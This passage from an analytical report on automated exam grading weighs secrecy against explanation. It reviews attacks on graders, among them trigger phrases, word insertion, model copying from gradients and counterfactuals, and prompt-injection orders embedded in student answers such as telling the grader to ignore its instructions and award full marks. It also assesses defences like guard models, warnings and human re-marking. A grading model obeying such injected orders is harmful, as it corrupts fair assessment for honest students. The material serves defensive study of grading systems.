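To see how this kind of narrowing would affect a grade, suppose a grader fails any answer to the seed question that doesn't mention water or another liquid, or that has fewer than eight words. The liquid rule comes from the rubric, but the length rule is an unreliable feature that somebody should have removed.

The child's sentence about standing up has twelve words and mentions no liquid, so it fails under the liquid rule. Suppose 80 past answers failed under the same rule, and the board adds two more conditions to narrow the explanation. Of these, 20 talk about holding the plant up, 40 have more than ten words and 50 contain "because". Adding "talks about holding the plant up" leaves 20 answers. If 12 of those contain "because" and 8 have more than ten words, the length condition would remove 12 more answers, while the "because" condition would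 remove 8.

The child would then read, "Your answer failed because it mentions no liquid, talks about holding the plant up and has more than ten words." This explanation covers 8 past answers, compared with 80 for the bare rule, and it is faithful by the definition above.

It is also a worse explanation. The part about holding the plant up may help, since it identifies what the child wrote instead of the right idea. But the part about length suggests writing less, and the child can't tell which of the three conditions decided the grade. A child who cuts the sentence to nine words will fail again. The child would have learned more from the bare rule, which the board had no reason to hide because it is in the rubric.

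"Because the seed needs liquid", the fair but brief answer from Filighera's test, has only five words. It therefore fails the length rule, and a faithful explanation has to include "fewer than eight words". The board might add that the answer doesn't mention the plant and contains "because". An honest student could see from this explanation that something is wrong with the grader. A student who wants to exploit the grader can change one property at a time and will know within three submissions that length decides the grade. Two students who compare their explanations may learn this without resubmitting, because both explanations contain the length condition while the added conditions may differ.

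For this grader, then, narrowing hides the good rule but barely hides the bad one. A board with readable rules can more simply read the list, delete the length rule and publish the rest.

Zhong and colleagues leave advice about what to change out of their explanations because applicants often can't change their credit history, because the advice would reveal which features the model uses, and because the law, as they read it, requires explanations but not advice. Students, by contrast, can change their answers, and feedback exists largely to help them do so. But advice would reveal features to students just as it would to applicants, since a student who hears that a longer answer would have passed knows that length counts.

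### Limits on submissions

A board that gives only marks and rubric reasons still has to consider how often students can submit answers. If it follows Filighera and colleagues' advice to limit feedback and allows five submissions a week over a 12-week term, each student gets 60. That is plenty for practice but very few for an automated search for answers that fool the grader.

But a class of 300 students can pool its results, which gives 300 × 5 × 12 = 18,000 queries, nine times what each attacker had in the experiments on credit records. The attacks that Oksuz and colleagues review range from ten queries to twenty million, depending on the model and what it returns, so 18,000 could be more than enough or far too few.

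Pooling also saves time. Testing each word of the child's sentence requires twelve queries, which would take one student more than two weeks, but twelve friends could do it in an afternoon.

Some pooling is likely. Filighera and colleagues cite research on open online courses where learners created extra accounts to collect the solutions. In smaller courses that didn't allow second accounts, students shared valid answers with each other. Comparing feedback is also a normal way to study, so a school could hardly forbid it.

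Most of the 18,000 submissions would be honest attempts at various questions, and an attacker would learn much less from them than from carefully chosen ones. But just 30 cooperating students would have 1,800 queries to use as they liked. To keep the whole class below 2,000, the school would have to limit each student to six submissions a term, or one every two weeks, which would remove most of the benefit of automated feedback. A limit per student would still help against one person with a script, but checking for near-identical answers from different accounts would probably help more against a group.

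### Separate graders and delayed release

A school could use one grader for practice and another for the exam. The practice grader could explain its grades in detail, while the exam grader would return nothing until the exam was over. What students learned about the practice grader would help them cheat on the exam only if the same tricks worked on the exam grader.

If the practice and exam graders share training data, they could also share flaws, as with a retrained grader. Training them on different answers should help, but the less similar the graders are, the less reliably practice marks predict exam marks. The school also has to check both graders against human markers.

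Boards can also publish real answers after an exam, with an examiner's comments on why each one got its mark. These examples show students what the rubric means in practice, which a rubric line such as "explains the role of the root" may not. They come too late for anyone who has just sat the exam, but next year's students can use them.

How safe this is depends on what the board publishes. A few dozen answers with comments written by people reveal little about the grader, especially if the examiners chose clear cases in which machine and rubric agree. For the same reason, they are of little use for holding the grader to account. Thousands of answers with the machine's own scores would reveal much more, because anyone could train a copy on them without querying the grader. Limits on queries do not protect what is already public, and Oksuz and colleagues make a similar point about the simplified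 models that owners publish to explain complicated ones.

### Proving that one grader marked everyone

Students who cannot see the grading model have to trust that the company uses only one. The company could switch to a cheaper model on a busy day, or explain grades with a different model from the one that produced them. In *ExpProof*, Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025) call this model swapping and show how to rule it out with cryptography while keeping the model secret.

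Before the exam, the board would publish a commitment, a short string calculated from the grader's weights and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the weights from the string, and the board cannot find other weights that fit it. With each grade, the board would supply a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the student verify that the committed model produced the grade but reveals nothing else about the model.

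ExpProof does this for a prediction together with its LIME explanation. It also proves that the owner ran LIME correctly, using random samples that the owner could not choose to its advantage. For small neural networks and standard LIME, making a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it 0.12 seconds. The proof doesn't make LIME more accurate, and it doesn't stop the explanations from revealing information about the model.

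Language models are much larger, but proofs for them have recently become affordable. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) reports a proof for an open model with 32 billion parameters that took 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost 6.4 cents. It covered 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), enough for a rubric, an answer and a written reason. At that rate, proofs for 100,000 answers would cost $6,400 and take about 107 days on one processor, though a national exam board could spread the work over several machines. However, Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, and Solberg estimates that a closed model's weights would leak after about 20,000 of them, a fifth of the number needed for that exam.

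*Progress on provable inference for large language models* (Anthropic, 2026) presents FlashProve, a system whose proofs hide the model's weights. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that making a proof takes around 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary server needs to read the same input.

Sable and FlashProve both prove results for a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, because ordinary rounding can vary from one run to the next. On a standard test text, Sable's version chose the same next token as the original model at 86.3% of positions. A board would therefore have to grade with the whole-number version and compare its grades with those of human markers.

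Song avoids the substitute model by checking random samples of the calculation that the provider actually ran. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. The check is good enough to catch a company that secretly uses a cheaper model, but it is weaker for grading, because a mark may be a single token that someone could change without being caught.

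Even a perfect proof establishes only that everyone faced the same grader. If the committed grader rewards adverbs, it rewards them for everybody.

### Auditors and human re-marking

To check the grader's quality, a board could give full access to auditors and nobody else. The auditors could use the weights to look for unreliable features and compare scores across groups of students, and they would have no grade at stake. Like an explanation, their published report could help students game the grader, since students who read that it overrates long answers would know to write more. The board would need time to repair the flaw before the auditors published it.

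An audit can also go wrong when a model's owner knows the test in advance. In *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues (2026) took the role of a dishonest company that has seen the auditor's data. They forged training data without tampering with the training procedure or breaking any cryptography. A model trained on the forged data in the normal way passed the audit with over 99% accuracy but scored below 30% on fresh data of the same kind. Six of the nine published auditing schemes they examined were at least partly open to such attacks.

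The remedy is to make the owner commit to a model first and then test it on data that had no part in building it. For a grader, the test data should be newly written answers marked by people, with a new set for each audit if the owner gets to see the old one. A public collection such as SciEntsBank would be unsuitable because the owner may already have used it to build the model. This is more work than most audits, but exam boards are well placed to do it because every exam produces thousands of new answers.

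None of this helps a student who has just received a wrong grade. To correct it, the board needs a person to read the answer again. Ofqual's *Reviews of marking and moderation for GCSE, AS and A level* (2025) describes how this works in England, where Ofqual regulates exams. Schools and colleges send requests to the exam board, which doesn't accept them from students directly. If the review finds an error, the board corrects the mark without having to establish how the original marker arrived at it.

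The same procedure suits automated grades. The second marker compares the answer with the rubric and can write down the result, so the student gets the justification promised under the middle position, from someone who has made the comparison. A grade that the rubric doesn't support is withdrawn, and the board can keep the flaw that caused it private while fixing it.

Re-marking costs money, and students rarely ask for it when a mark is too high. To catch some of those cases, Filighera and colleagues recommend that automated graders refer answers to a person whenever their confidence is low, which they say would have caught many of their own adversarial answers. They also advise training the people who check these answers. In their survey, markers who knew that some answers might be manipulated wanted to take action in 14 of 120 ratings of unaltered answers, but in only 5 of 90 ratings of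 altered ones. Without other clues, they tended to suspect answers that were wrong or badly written. An untrained second marker who looks for cheating instead of just marking the answer may accuse honest students whose English is poor.

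## Whether secrecy keeps attackers out

Since 2020 researchers have been testing how well students could fool a grader without seeing its weights. They first tested graders trained on marked answers, and later general language models.

### A class that saw only verdicts

In the most realistic of the early experiments, Filighera and colleagues had university students look for a grader's mistakes. The 24 students, who were taking a course on educational technology at the Technical University of Darmstadt, had a week to submit answers on a web page that showed only whether the grader labeled each answer correct, incorrect or contradictory (the opposite of the reference answer). They knew only that the grader was based on BERT, and they could earn bonus points for the final exam by reporting the best mistakes.

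They submitted 620 answers. The researchers excluded one from the analysis, an unexpected attempt to run program code on the server. The grader accepted 44 of the 328 incorrect answers (13.4%) and 10 of the 29 contradictory answers.

Fourteen students wrote comments on the grader. Six had noticed that the right keywords earned credit in any order, and one student got credit for a sentence in which a *Star Wars* character eats "plant water". Four found that small, often meaningless changes could change a verdict, and three found that the grader ignored negation. Most of the class had little experience with language technology, yet the students found these weaknesses within a week, seeing only the grader's verdicts.

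The most common complaint, from eight students, was that the grader rejected good answers. It accepted only 130 of the 262 correct answers and sometimes rejected definitions copied word for word from Wikipedia. The students were looking for mistakes, so an ordinary class would probably have fewer good answers rejected. But a grader this unreliable gives even honest students a reason to learn what it accepts.

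### Trigger phrases and transfer

Most students can use a weakness in a grader that somebody else has found. In *Fooling Automatic Short Answer Grading Systems*, Filighera, Steuer and Rensing (2020) looked for trigger phrases that a student could put in front of any answer. They trained ten BERT graders on SciEntsBank, a collection of schoolchildren's science answers, and attacked the best one, Model 8.

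The search used gradients, so it required access to the model's internals. It began with a meaningless phrase, used the gradient to pick replacement words that pushed verdicts towards "correct", kept the best combinations and repeated the process. The researchers tried a few thousand phrases on 1,227 incorrect answers from Beetle, a separate collection about electricity. They then tested the best twenty on SciEntsBank answers that Model 8 had not seen. Two-word phrases worked best, and phrases that short are easy to memorise.

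The table gives the share of incorrect answers that Model 8 accepted.

| Test answers | No phrase | Best phrase |
|---|---|---|
| New answers to familiar questions | 12.4% | 21.3% |
| New questions | 27.4% | 37.5% |
| New subjects | 22.0% | 37.1% |

The class's wrong answers, at 13.4%, did hardly better than those in the first row, which came from children who weren't trying to cheat. Both graders were built by the same method. The researchers call 13.4% a lower bound because students usually stopped submitting wrong answers once they had a reliable trick. That is fair, since the figure includes their failed experiments and in an exam they would use only what had worked, but the figure doesn't measure how well the tricks worked.

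The researchers point out that at a rate of 37.5%, a student could pass an exam with a 50% pass mark by answering only 20% of the questions correctly. To see why, let *k* be the share of questions the student gets right and *m* the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. If the grader accepts every right answer, the student's mark is

*k* + (1 − *k*)*m*.

Setting this to 0.5 gives *k* = (0.5 − *m*)/(1 − *m*), which is 0.125/0.625 = 0.2 when *m* = 0.375. On a 100-question exam, the student gets 20 right, and the grader accepts 30 of the 80 wrong answers.

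The phrase accounts for only part of the reduction in how many right answers the student needs. Without it, *m* is 0.274, and the student passes with 31 right answers. The grader's ordinary errors therefore lower the requirement by 19, and the phrase lowers it by another 11. On familiar questions, which are more likely in an exam, the phrase lowers the requirement from 43 right answers to 36.

The calculation also depends on the grader accepting every right answer. If it accepted only half, as it did in the class, a right answer would be worth 0.5 marks on average and a wrong answer with the phrase would be worth 0.375, so the student would need to get everything right to reach 50. An ordinary exam falls somewhere between these two cases. Many of the wrong answers that were accepted because of the phrases showed at least a vague familiarity with the topic, so a student who knew nothing might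 gain less.

The paper makes the strong claim that the phrases work across models and datasets, "nullifying the defense strategy of keeping grading models or data secret". An attack is said to transfer when it is found on one model and also works on another. If attacks transferred reliably, a student could train a grader at home, find phrases that fool it and use them on the school's grader.

To test this, the researchers tried the phrases from Model 8 on Model 4, another of the ten. One phrase raised the share of wrong answers that Model 4 accepted on new questions from 27% to 50%, which is enough to pass without any right answers. However, Model 4 had the same architecture as Model 8 and had learned from the same marked answers. Anyone who could build such a close copy of the school's grader would already have its training data.

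The researchers also picked that phrase after seeing how all the phrases did on Model 4. A student working at home would have picked the one that did best on Model 8, which reduced the number of wrong answers Model 4 accepted from 100 to 97 on new questions and from 646 to 495 on new subjects. Other phrases helped on both models, but a student could not have known in advance which ones, even though the two graders are so similar.

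The test with the electricity answers is more convincing. It shows that an attacker can search for phrases without having the school's marked answers. But the attacker in that test had the school's model, so the study never tried an attack that used a different model trained on different data. The test shows that secrecy offers less protection than it seems to, but it may still offer some.

A way to test the phrases would help an attacker most. A student with twenty candidates and a set of graded exercises could add each phrase to the start of a few wrong answers and keep the one that worked. Hiding the weights therefore protects much better against cheating if the grader returns no results before the exam.

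### Adjectives and adverbs

Two years later the Darmstadt group tried an attack that didn't use gradients. Filighera and colleagues took the 100 most frequent adjectives and adverbs from a collection of English texts, after removing words such as "not". A program inserted the adjectives before nouns and the adverbs before verbs in wrong answers, submitted every version and recorded which words most often changed the verdict. A student could then memorise those words and use them in an exam.

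The child's sentence about the root has seven places for an extra word, so there are about 700 versions to try. At five submissions a week, one student would need almost three years to try them all, but a class of 300 splitting the work could do it in a few days.

The attack lowered BERT's accuracy by 10 percentage points on new answers to familiar questions, 17 on new questions and 15 on new subjects. T5, the newer model, did no better, losing 16, 21 and 17 points. An answer counts as lost in these figures if any insertion worked. On familiar questions, 1,137 successful insertions into BERT's test answers came from just 26 answers, about 44 each, and most answers withstood every insertion. A student in an exam has one attempt per answer and cannot tell whether that answer is vulnerable, so memorised words would help less than these figures suggest.

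For comparison, the researchers ran TextFooler, an established attack that uses the grader's probabilities to find important words and replaces them with synonyms. The same BERT grader lost 8, 13 and 15 points under this attack, slightly less than under the attack that used only verdicts. The two attacks change the text in different ways, so the comparison doesn't cleanly measure how much the probabilities help an attacker, but hiding them clearly did not make the grader safe.

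Seven experienced university markers rated thirty answers on five-point scales. Four saw the original versions and three saw the altered ones. Those who saw the altered answers were not significantly more suspicious (an average of 1.99, against 1.85 for the originals), though the researchers concede that a larger study might find a small rise. The markers also rated the altered answers as no more correct than the originals (2.81 against 3.01), so a person who marks such an answer without suspecting it will usually still give it the low mark it deserves.

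### Orders to the grader

Language models made possible a much simpler attack called prompt injection. A language-model grader receives the teacher's instructions, the rubric and the student's answer as one long text, so it may treat a sentence in the answer as another instruction. A student can try this knowing only that a language model will read the answer, without knowing any of the grader's unreliable features.

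Estonia plans to move its school-leaving exams to computers from 2027. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) added a sentence to the end of 100 ninth-grade essays from a national trial exam there, telling the grader to ignore its instructions and give the maximum score. GPT-4.1 then marked every essay on nine criteria, each worth up to three points.

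The sentence raised essay scores by an average of 6.43 points out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. GPT-4.1 normally gave this age group about 17.8 points, so an average essay could gain only about nine more, and the sentence added about 70% of that. The researchers describe the test as small and unsystematic. Their prompt contained no protection, and a person reading the essay would have noticed the sentence at once.

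In programming assignments, students can easily put such orders in code comments, which the computer ignores but the grader reads. Sahoo, Majhi and colleagues (2025), in *How to Trick Your AI TA*, created about 25,000 altered submissions using more than twenty techniques and gave them to six models. They counted an attack as successful if the mark exceeded the deserved one by more than 15%.

Asking the grader to play a lenient examiner succeeded about 88% of the time and added about 51 marks out of 100. The next best technique added 19, and most added little. The average gain across all techniques was below five marks for every model, and one attempt at persuasion lowered the grade by 24 marks with Llama 3.2. A student who chose a technique at random would probably gain little, but role-play is so well known that few students would need to guess.

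*GradingAttack* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of attack on seven open models. One used strings of text that a program had optimised using gradients, which requires access to the model's weights. The other used plain role-play instructions, which don't require that access, and it succeeded more often. Average success rates ranged from 38% to 49% for the plain instructions and from 15% to 28% for the optimised strings, depending on the dataset.

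However, most of those instructions were at the very end of the grading prompt, where students cannot write. Moving them next to the student's answer cut the success rate from 49% to between 15% and 30% on questions from China's university entrance exam. Success also varied widely between models. On SciEntsBank, the same instruction worked almost every time on one Qwen model and about 5% of the time on Llama 3.1.

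### Attackers who know nothing about the grader

*Important You should give me full credits!* (Li, Filippov and colleagues, June 2026) puts the attacker in a student's position more carefully. The attacker doesn't know the model, the grading prompt, the rubric or the questions, and has to attach the same text to every answer. The researchers collected 100 real answers to each of 30 questions in artificial intelligence, essay writing, chemistry and earth science. Five language models graded them with and without the added text.

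They produced the texts in three ways:

- They wrote five short orders by hand, without any feedback from a grader. The orders claimed, for example, that the rubric had changed.
- They had a second language model write an order, look at the scores it earned on practice answers, and revise it over several rounds.
- They invented 32 examples of graded answers, all with full marks whatever their quality, and placed them before the student's answer.

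On average, the added text raised 56.9% of the scores. This counts any rise, however small, and some may be due to chance. *Beyond Unit Tests* (Hajizada, Ansari and Di Caro, 2026) had GPT-5 mini grade the same 23 homework assignments five times, and only 13% of students received the same total each time. The June study averaged five gradings per answer, which reduces this variation but doesn't remove it. With GPT-5 mini, the second language model's order raised around 30% of the scores but raised the average by no more than 3% of the scale. Chance alone could produce much of that.

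Chance cannot explain the results of the hand-written orders. They raised every score that Llama 3.1 8B gave, by an average of 40% to 83% of the scale, and 84% to 91% of the scores that Gemini 3 Flash gave. But they raised fewer than 10% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores and lowered its average on some questions. The invented examples, however, worked on Claude too, raising as many as 72% of its scores on one of the four sets of answers.

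Because the models differ so much, a school has a good reason not to name the one it uses. A student who doesn't know whether Claude or Llama will grade the exam can't tell whether writing an order in an answer will earn full marks or only leave proof of cheating. Many students might still take the risk, because the hand-written orders raised most scores on every set of answers for three of the five models.

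The second language model was the only attacker that learned from the grader, yet its orders did worse than those the researchers wrote by hand without feedback. Li and colleagues attribute this to the attacker having little to improve on, because it could see from a score that an order had failed but not why. The attacker also practised only on Gemini 3 Flash, so part of the weakness may come from having to transfer its orders to the other models. But even on Gemini, they did much worse than the hand-written ones.

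This is the best evidence so far for returning scores without reasons, but it is incomplete because the researchers did not test how much better the same attacker would do with written reasons. It also gives schools little reassurance, since withholding feedback does not hinder an attacker who can manage without it.

Attacks seem to transfer more easily between language models than they did between the Darmstadt graders. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks on language models that evaluate text, describes short phrases that researchers found using small stand-in models and that then raised the scores given by large ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that attacks found on one open model succeeded on another between 50.5% and 62.6% of the time. Neither result comes from student answers, but a language model that grades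 students does much the same job.

### Warnings and guard models

The June study also tested two defences that a school could add without retraining anything. One is a warning in the grading prompt, which might tell the grader to treat everything between two markers as the student's answer and ignore any instructions in it. The other is a guard model, a separate program that reads each answer first and holds back any that seem to contain instructions. The table shows the percentage of scores that still rose, using PIGuard, the better of the two main guard models.

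| Grader | Hand-written orders, warning | Hand-written orders, guard | Invented examples, warning | Invented examples, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54 | 6 | 73 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56 | 22 | 56 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3 | 1 | 40 | 16 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23 | 4 | 84 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95 | 7 | 73 | 18 |

The warnings changed the scores of honest answers by less than 1%. Their position seems to matter. In Qwen3 4B, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injected instruction by 54.5%, while warnings placed after the answer, when the model had already processed the instruction, reduced it by about 30%.

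The guard did much better, but the figures slightly overstate its performance. They are calculated as if every answer it catches gets the mark it would have had without the order, which would require someone to remove the order and grade the rest. Guards also do best against attacks that resemble known ones. The second guard model, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the hand-written orders, but only 6.5% of those the language model wrote and 3.3% of the invented examples.

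False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real exam than in the experiment. PIGuard caught 94% of the hand-written orders, and 99.6% of its alarms were right, but half of the answers in that test contained an order. This implies that it flagged about 4 in every 1,000 honest answers. If 100 of 10,000 exam answers contained an order, the guard would catch 94 of them but also flag nearly 40 honest answers, so more than a quarter of the flagged students would be innocent. A flag can be a reason for a person to read the answer, but it doesn't prove cheating.

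Hajizada and colleagues used several such measures in a machine-learning course in spring 2026. Their system removes invisible characters, which students can use to hide instructions from human readers, and encloses each answer in markers that a student cannot forge. It also forces the grader's reply into a fixed format and keeps every score within the permitted range. A range limit cannot prevent full marks for a bad answer, so instructors reviewed every score before its release. This is manageable with 24 students, but a national exam board would have to choose which answers to review.

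### Old tricks on newer graders

Some tricks that worked on older graders no longer work. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) tested a scoring system their company had built with GPT-5-series models for a test of personal and professional skills. They altered 545 answers with an average score of 3.11 on a scale from 1 to 5.

Pasting a second copy of the answer below the first lowered the average score to 2.82. In an earlier study of a different kind of neural grader, the same trick had raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. Restating the scenario made answers 77% longer but changed the average by only 0.01. Adding a stock sentence about being respectful and non-judgmental raised the average to 3.28, a small gain that was perhaps partly deserved because the sentence is relevant. The company was testing its own product and tried only older tricks, not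 prompt injection.

Other weaknesses are new. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested language models that decide whether an answer is right, and found that GPT-4o accepted up to 35% of answers consisting only of punctuation. Two large open models accepted 60% to 90% of answers that contained only a stock opening phrase. A human marker would not make this mistake, and a simple program could reject such answers before the language model sees them.

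None of these experiments used the strongest models of late 2026, which may well be harder to fool. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted hand-written orders much better than the other models did. But more capable models have not always been safer. In the tests on programming assignments, the small Gemma 3 model resisted role-play best, while role-play succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini 97.5% of the time.

### What a school can still hide

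Nobody outside the laboratory had the weights of the Darmstadt graders, but if a school grades with GPT-4.1, its students can use the same model. The Estonian researchers paid about $20 to have it grade 781 essays, or less than three cents each. A student could test 100 versions of an essay at home for under $3, and any limit on submissions would not apply because the drafts would not go through the school's system.

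The school can still hide which model it uses and how the grading prompt is worded, and both affect whether an attack works. The survey of attacks on language-model judges reports that the prompt template alone can change a judge's robustness by up to 40 percentage points, so an instruction to the grader that works at home may fail in the exam. In Estonia the rubric is public. This makes it easier for a student to write a similar prompt, but it also lets honest students prepare.

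Secrecy is most useful against attacks that depend on one grader's quirks, such as adding adverbs or trigger phrases. It forces an attacker either to make hundreds of submissions or to test attacks on a copy of the grader and hope that they also work on the original. That may stop one student, but not a patient group with access to graded exercises.

Secrecy does almost nothing against keyword lists, empty answers and plain orders to the grader, because a student can try these knowing only that a machine will mark the exam, which schools should hardly keep from students. These are the attacks that people can recognise most easily. Secrecy most hinders the attacks that a human marker is least likely to notice, such as adding adverbs to raise the grade. An exam board can search stored answers for an order to the grader months later, but an extra adverb looks like ordinary writing.

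## How much an explanation adds to an attack

Students at Darmstadt fooled a grader after seeing only its verdicts. So if students fool a grader that also gives explanations, the explanations are not necessarily the cause. Measuring how much they contributed requires comparing two attacks that differ only in whether the attacker receives explanations.

Oksuz and colleagues call the difference in results marginal leakage. Their formula is

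Δ = *M*(*A* | *o*, *e*, *K*, *Q*) − *M*(*A* | *o*, *K*, *Q*).

*A* is the attack, and *M* measures how well it works, for example by the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The vertical bar means "given". The attacker sees the output *o*, such as a verdict or a score, in both cases, but the explanation *e* only in the first. *K* is what the attacker already knows, such as the rubric, and *Q* is the number of queries allowed. If the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers from attackers with explanations and 15% from attackers without them, the marginal leakage would be 5 percentage points. Another measure is how many fewer queries an attacker with explanations needs to reach the same level of success.

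Many studies change other parts of the attack along with the explanation. Oksuz and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who used explanations to work out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Liu's attack did much better than older ones, but so did a version without explanations, because part of the improvement came from a new way of making queries.

### A grader with fifty features

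Suppose a grader of e-rater's kind measures 50 features of an essay, multiplies each by a weight and adds a constant:

*s* = *b* + *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*₅₀*x*₅₀.

The attacker can measure the features but doesn't know the 50 weights or the constant *b*. This grader's gradient is the list of weights, so one gradient explanation reveals them all. The attacker can then work out *b* from the score.

An attacker who sees only exact scores can find the grader's 51 unknown numbers by submitting one essay and then 50 variants, each changing a single feature. If one more unit of the seventh feature raises the score by 0.3, then *w*₇ is 0.3. Each score supplies one equation, so the attacker needs at least 51 queries. Changing just one feature of a real essay is hard, but the attacker can also solve the equations for any 51 essays that differ enough.

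Pass/fail verdicts contain much less information. An attacker can't learn the absolute size of the weights from them, since doubling every weight, the constant and the pass mark would leave all verdicts unchanged. The attacker still has to find 50 numbers, which give the relative weights and the position of the pass mark. If each number is to be narrowed down to one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible values, there are 2⁵⁰⁰ possible graders. The attacker can't count on a verdict to rule out more than half of those that remain, and so needs at least 500 queries. With a gradient explanation, only the pass mark remains unknown, and about ten verdicts are enough to find it.

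| What the grader returns | Queries without explanations | Queries with gradient explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 51 | 1 |
| Pass or fail | at least 500 | about 10 |

The marginal leakage depends on the query budget. With 11 queries and exact scores, an attacker without explanations knows 10 of the 50 weights, while an attacker with explanations knows all 50, a difference of 80 percentage points. With 51 queries the difference is zero. The table also shows that an explanation saves an attacker more queries when the grader otherwise returns little, so adding explanations is a greater risk for a school that shows only verdicts.

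### Copying a model from its gradients

Real graders are rarely this simple, and the best measurements for complex models come from image recognition. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) tested how many queries an attacker needs to build a working copy of a neural network. For a small network that recognised handwritten digits, a copy reached 95% accuracy after 10 queries that returned gradients as well as predictions. With predictions alone, it took 1,000. For a similar network that sorted colour photographs, the figures were 100 and 10,000.

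The saving was smaller for larger networks. Gradients reduced the number of queries about tenfold for VGG11 and ResNet-18, two image models. They helped very little when the researchers tried to copy VGG11 using a network built like ResNet-18. An attacker who doesn't know what kind of model a school uses could have the same problem, although gradients saved many queries for some other mismatched pairs.

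Milli and colleagues also explain mathematically why gradients are useful to an attacker, using a network with one layer of hidden units. Each unit is either on or off for a given input. The gradient stays the same until a unit switches, then jumps by an amount that reveals that unit's weights. An attacker can find the jump by searching along a line through the possible inputs, repeatedly halving the interval that contains it. For *h* hidden units and *d* input values, the number of queries needed grows roughly in proportion to *h* log *h*. Without gradients, it grows at least in proportion to *d* × *h*.

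Part of the advantage is that a gradient contains more numbers. A digit image has 784 pixels, so each gradient has 784 values, whereas a prediction has ten, one for each digit. The comparison is still fair for a school, which can limit queries but not what an attacker does with the replies. The difference in size suggests that shorter explanations would help an attacker less. The smaller standard version of BERT represents each word or part of a word by 768 numbers. The gradient for the child's twelve-word sentence about the root therefore has at least 9,216 values, while a list of word-importance scores has twelve.

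Milli and colleagues tried SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of slightly altered images to give people a clearer picture. Smoothing made practically no difference to the attack, so it is no substitute for shortening the explanation.

### Copying a model from counterfactuals and importance scores

A counterfactual explanation contains fewer numbers than a gradient, but it shows where the model's prediction changes. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) trained a network to predict from American census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. An attacker queried it with 1,000 invented people and received a prediction and a counterfactual for each. The attacker knew how common each age, occupation and other attribute was, but not which ones tended to occur together. The attacker's copy of the network agreed with the original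 on about 93% of real people. An attacker who also didn't know the frequencies made a copy that agreed on about 85%.

For comparison, the researchers trained a copy on predictions alone. It agreed with the original only 81% of the time, even with 8,059 queries about real people, so the explanations seem to have added at least 12 percentage points. But this copy was probably very weak. It was correct for 76% of people, and about 76% of the people in the dataset earn $50,000 or less, so it may have given everyone the same answer. Aïvodji and colleagues note that training sets without counterfactuals can be lopsided. A better attack without explanations would have narrowed the gap, perhaps by a lot.

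*DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) describes a way to copy a model with fewer queries. Suppose a grader passes any answer of at least 100 words. A student submits 40 words, fails, and receives a 100-word counterfactual. A copy trained on these two answers will tend to put the pass mark about halfway between them, at 70 words. If the student then submits the 100-word answer, its counterfactual is a 99-word answer that fails. The copy can now place the pass mark correctly because it has been trained on examples just on either side of it.

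A school could prevent this second step by explaining only failed answers, the ones students usually ask about. But a person who saw the first counterfactual might still guess the rule at once.

Wang and colleagues report that researchers disagree over whether counterfactuals reveal how a model works. Each counterfactual shows only a few things that matter for a single case, so some researchers argue that they don't. But an attacker can collect many, and for some simple kinds of model that can be enough to reconstruct the whole model. Khouna and colleagues, whose work Oksuz and colleagues review, recovered decision trees exactly from counterfactuals.

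Results for importance scores are more mixed. Of the comparisons in the review by Oksuz and colleagues, one by Yan and colleagues comes closest to isolating how much an explanation adds to an attack. They trained copies of image models with and without importance maps, using the same basic design. The maps raised accuracy by only 1.25 and 1.53 percentage points on two easy sets of images, but by 9.25 and 7.45 points on two harder ones.

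Oksuz and colleagues had earlier used LIME and SHAP scores to choose which queries to make next. This worked well on tables of data, where 100 queries were enough to closely copy a simple model that classified breast cancer cases. It did not work on images, because the scores for individual pixels were not informative enough. Words carry more meaning than pixels, so word scores might be more useful to an attacker. But the review found little research on text or language models.

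Some savings are also too small to matter in a school. Miura and colleagues used gradients to match another attack's results with 2.5 million queries instead of 20 million, but no class could submit even 2.5 million answers.

### Fooling a model

A copy of the grader helps a student get a better mark only as a place to practise before submitting the most promising answer to the school. Both Aïvodji and colleagues and Wang and colleagues mention attacks of this kind as a reason to worry about copying.

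But a copy that closely matches a grader isn't always useful for practicing an attack. The 93% figure measures agreement on ordinary cases, while an attacker is looking for unusual ones. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a copy can agree closely with a model on typical data and still differ from it elsewhere. For example, a copy of a school's grader might mark ordinary answers correctly but fail to reproduce how an extra adverb changes the verdict. A student may not need a good copy, though. With the fifty-feature grader, it is enough to know that length has a large positive weight.

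Explanations can also help an attacker directly by showing what to change. The 25 studies in the review do not cover this use, because Oksuz and colleagues excluded attacks aimed only at getting a wrong verdict. Amich and Eshete (2021) tested it in *Explanation-Guided Diagnosis of Machine Learning Evasion Attacks*, on seven malware detectors and one network that recognised handwritten digits. They used LIME and SHAP to restrict the changes made by existing attacks to features that counted towards the correct verdict.

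On average, this reduced the models' accuracy by a further 13.4 percentage points. The gain varied a great deal:

- Five detectors judged programs by their behaviour. The unguided attacks had already cut their accuracy to between 6% and 22%. With guidance, accuracy fell to zero for four of them and to 1.4% for the fifth.
- Two detectors judged the program files without running them. The accuracy of one fell from 56% to 27%. The other, a neural network, barely changed, from 12.1% to 11.7%.
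- The accuracy of the digit network fell from 33% to 25%.

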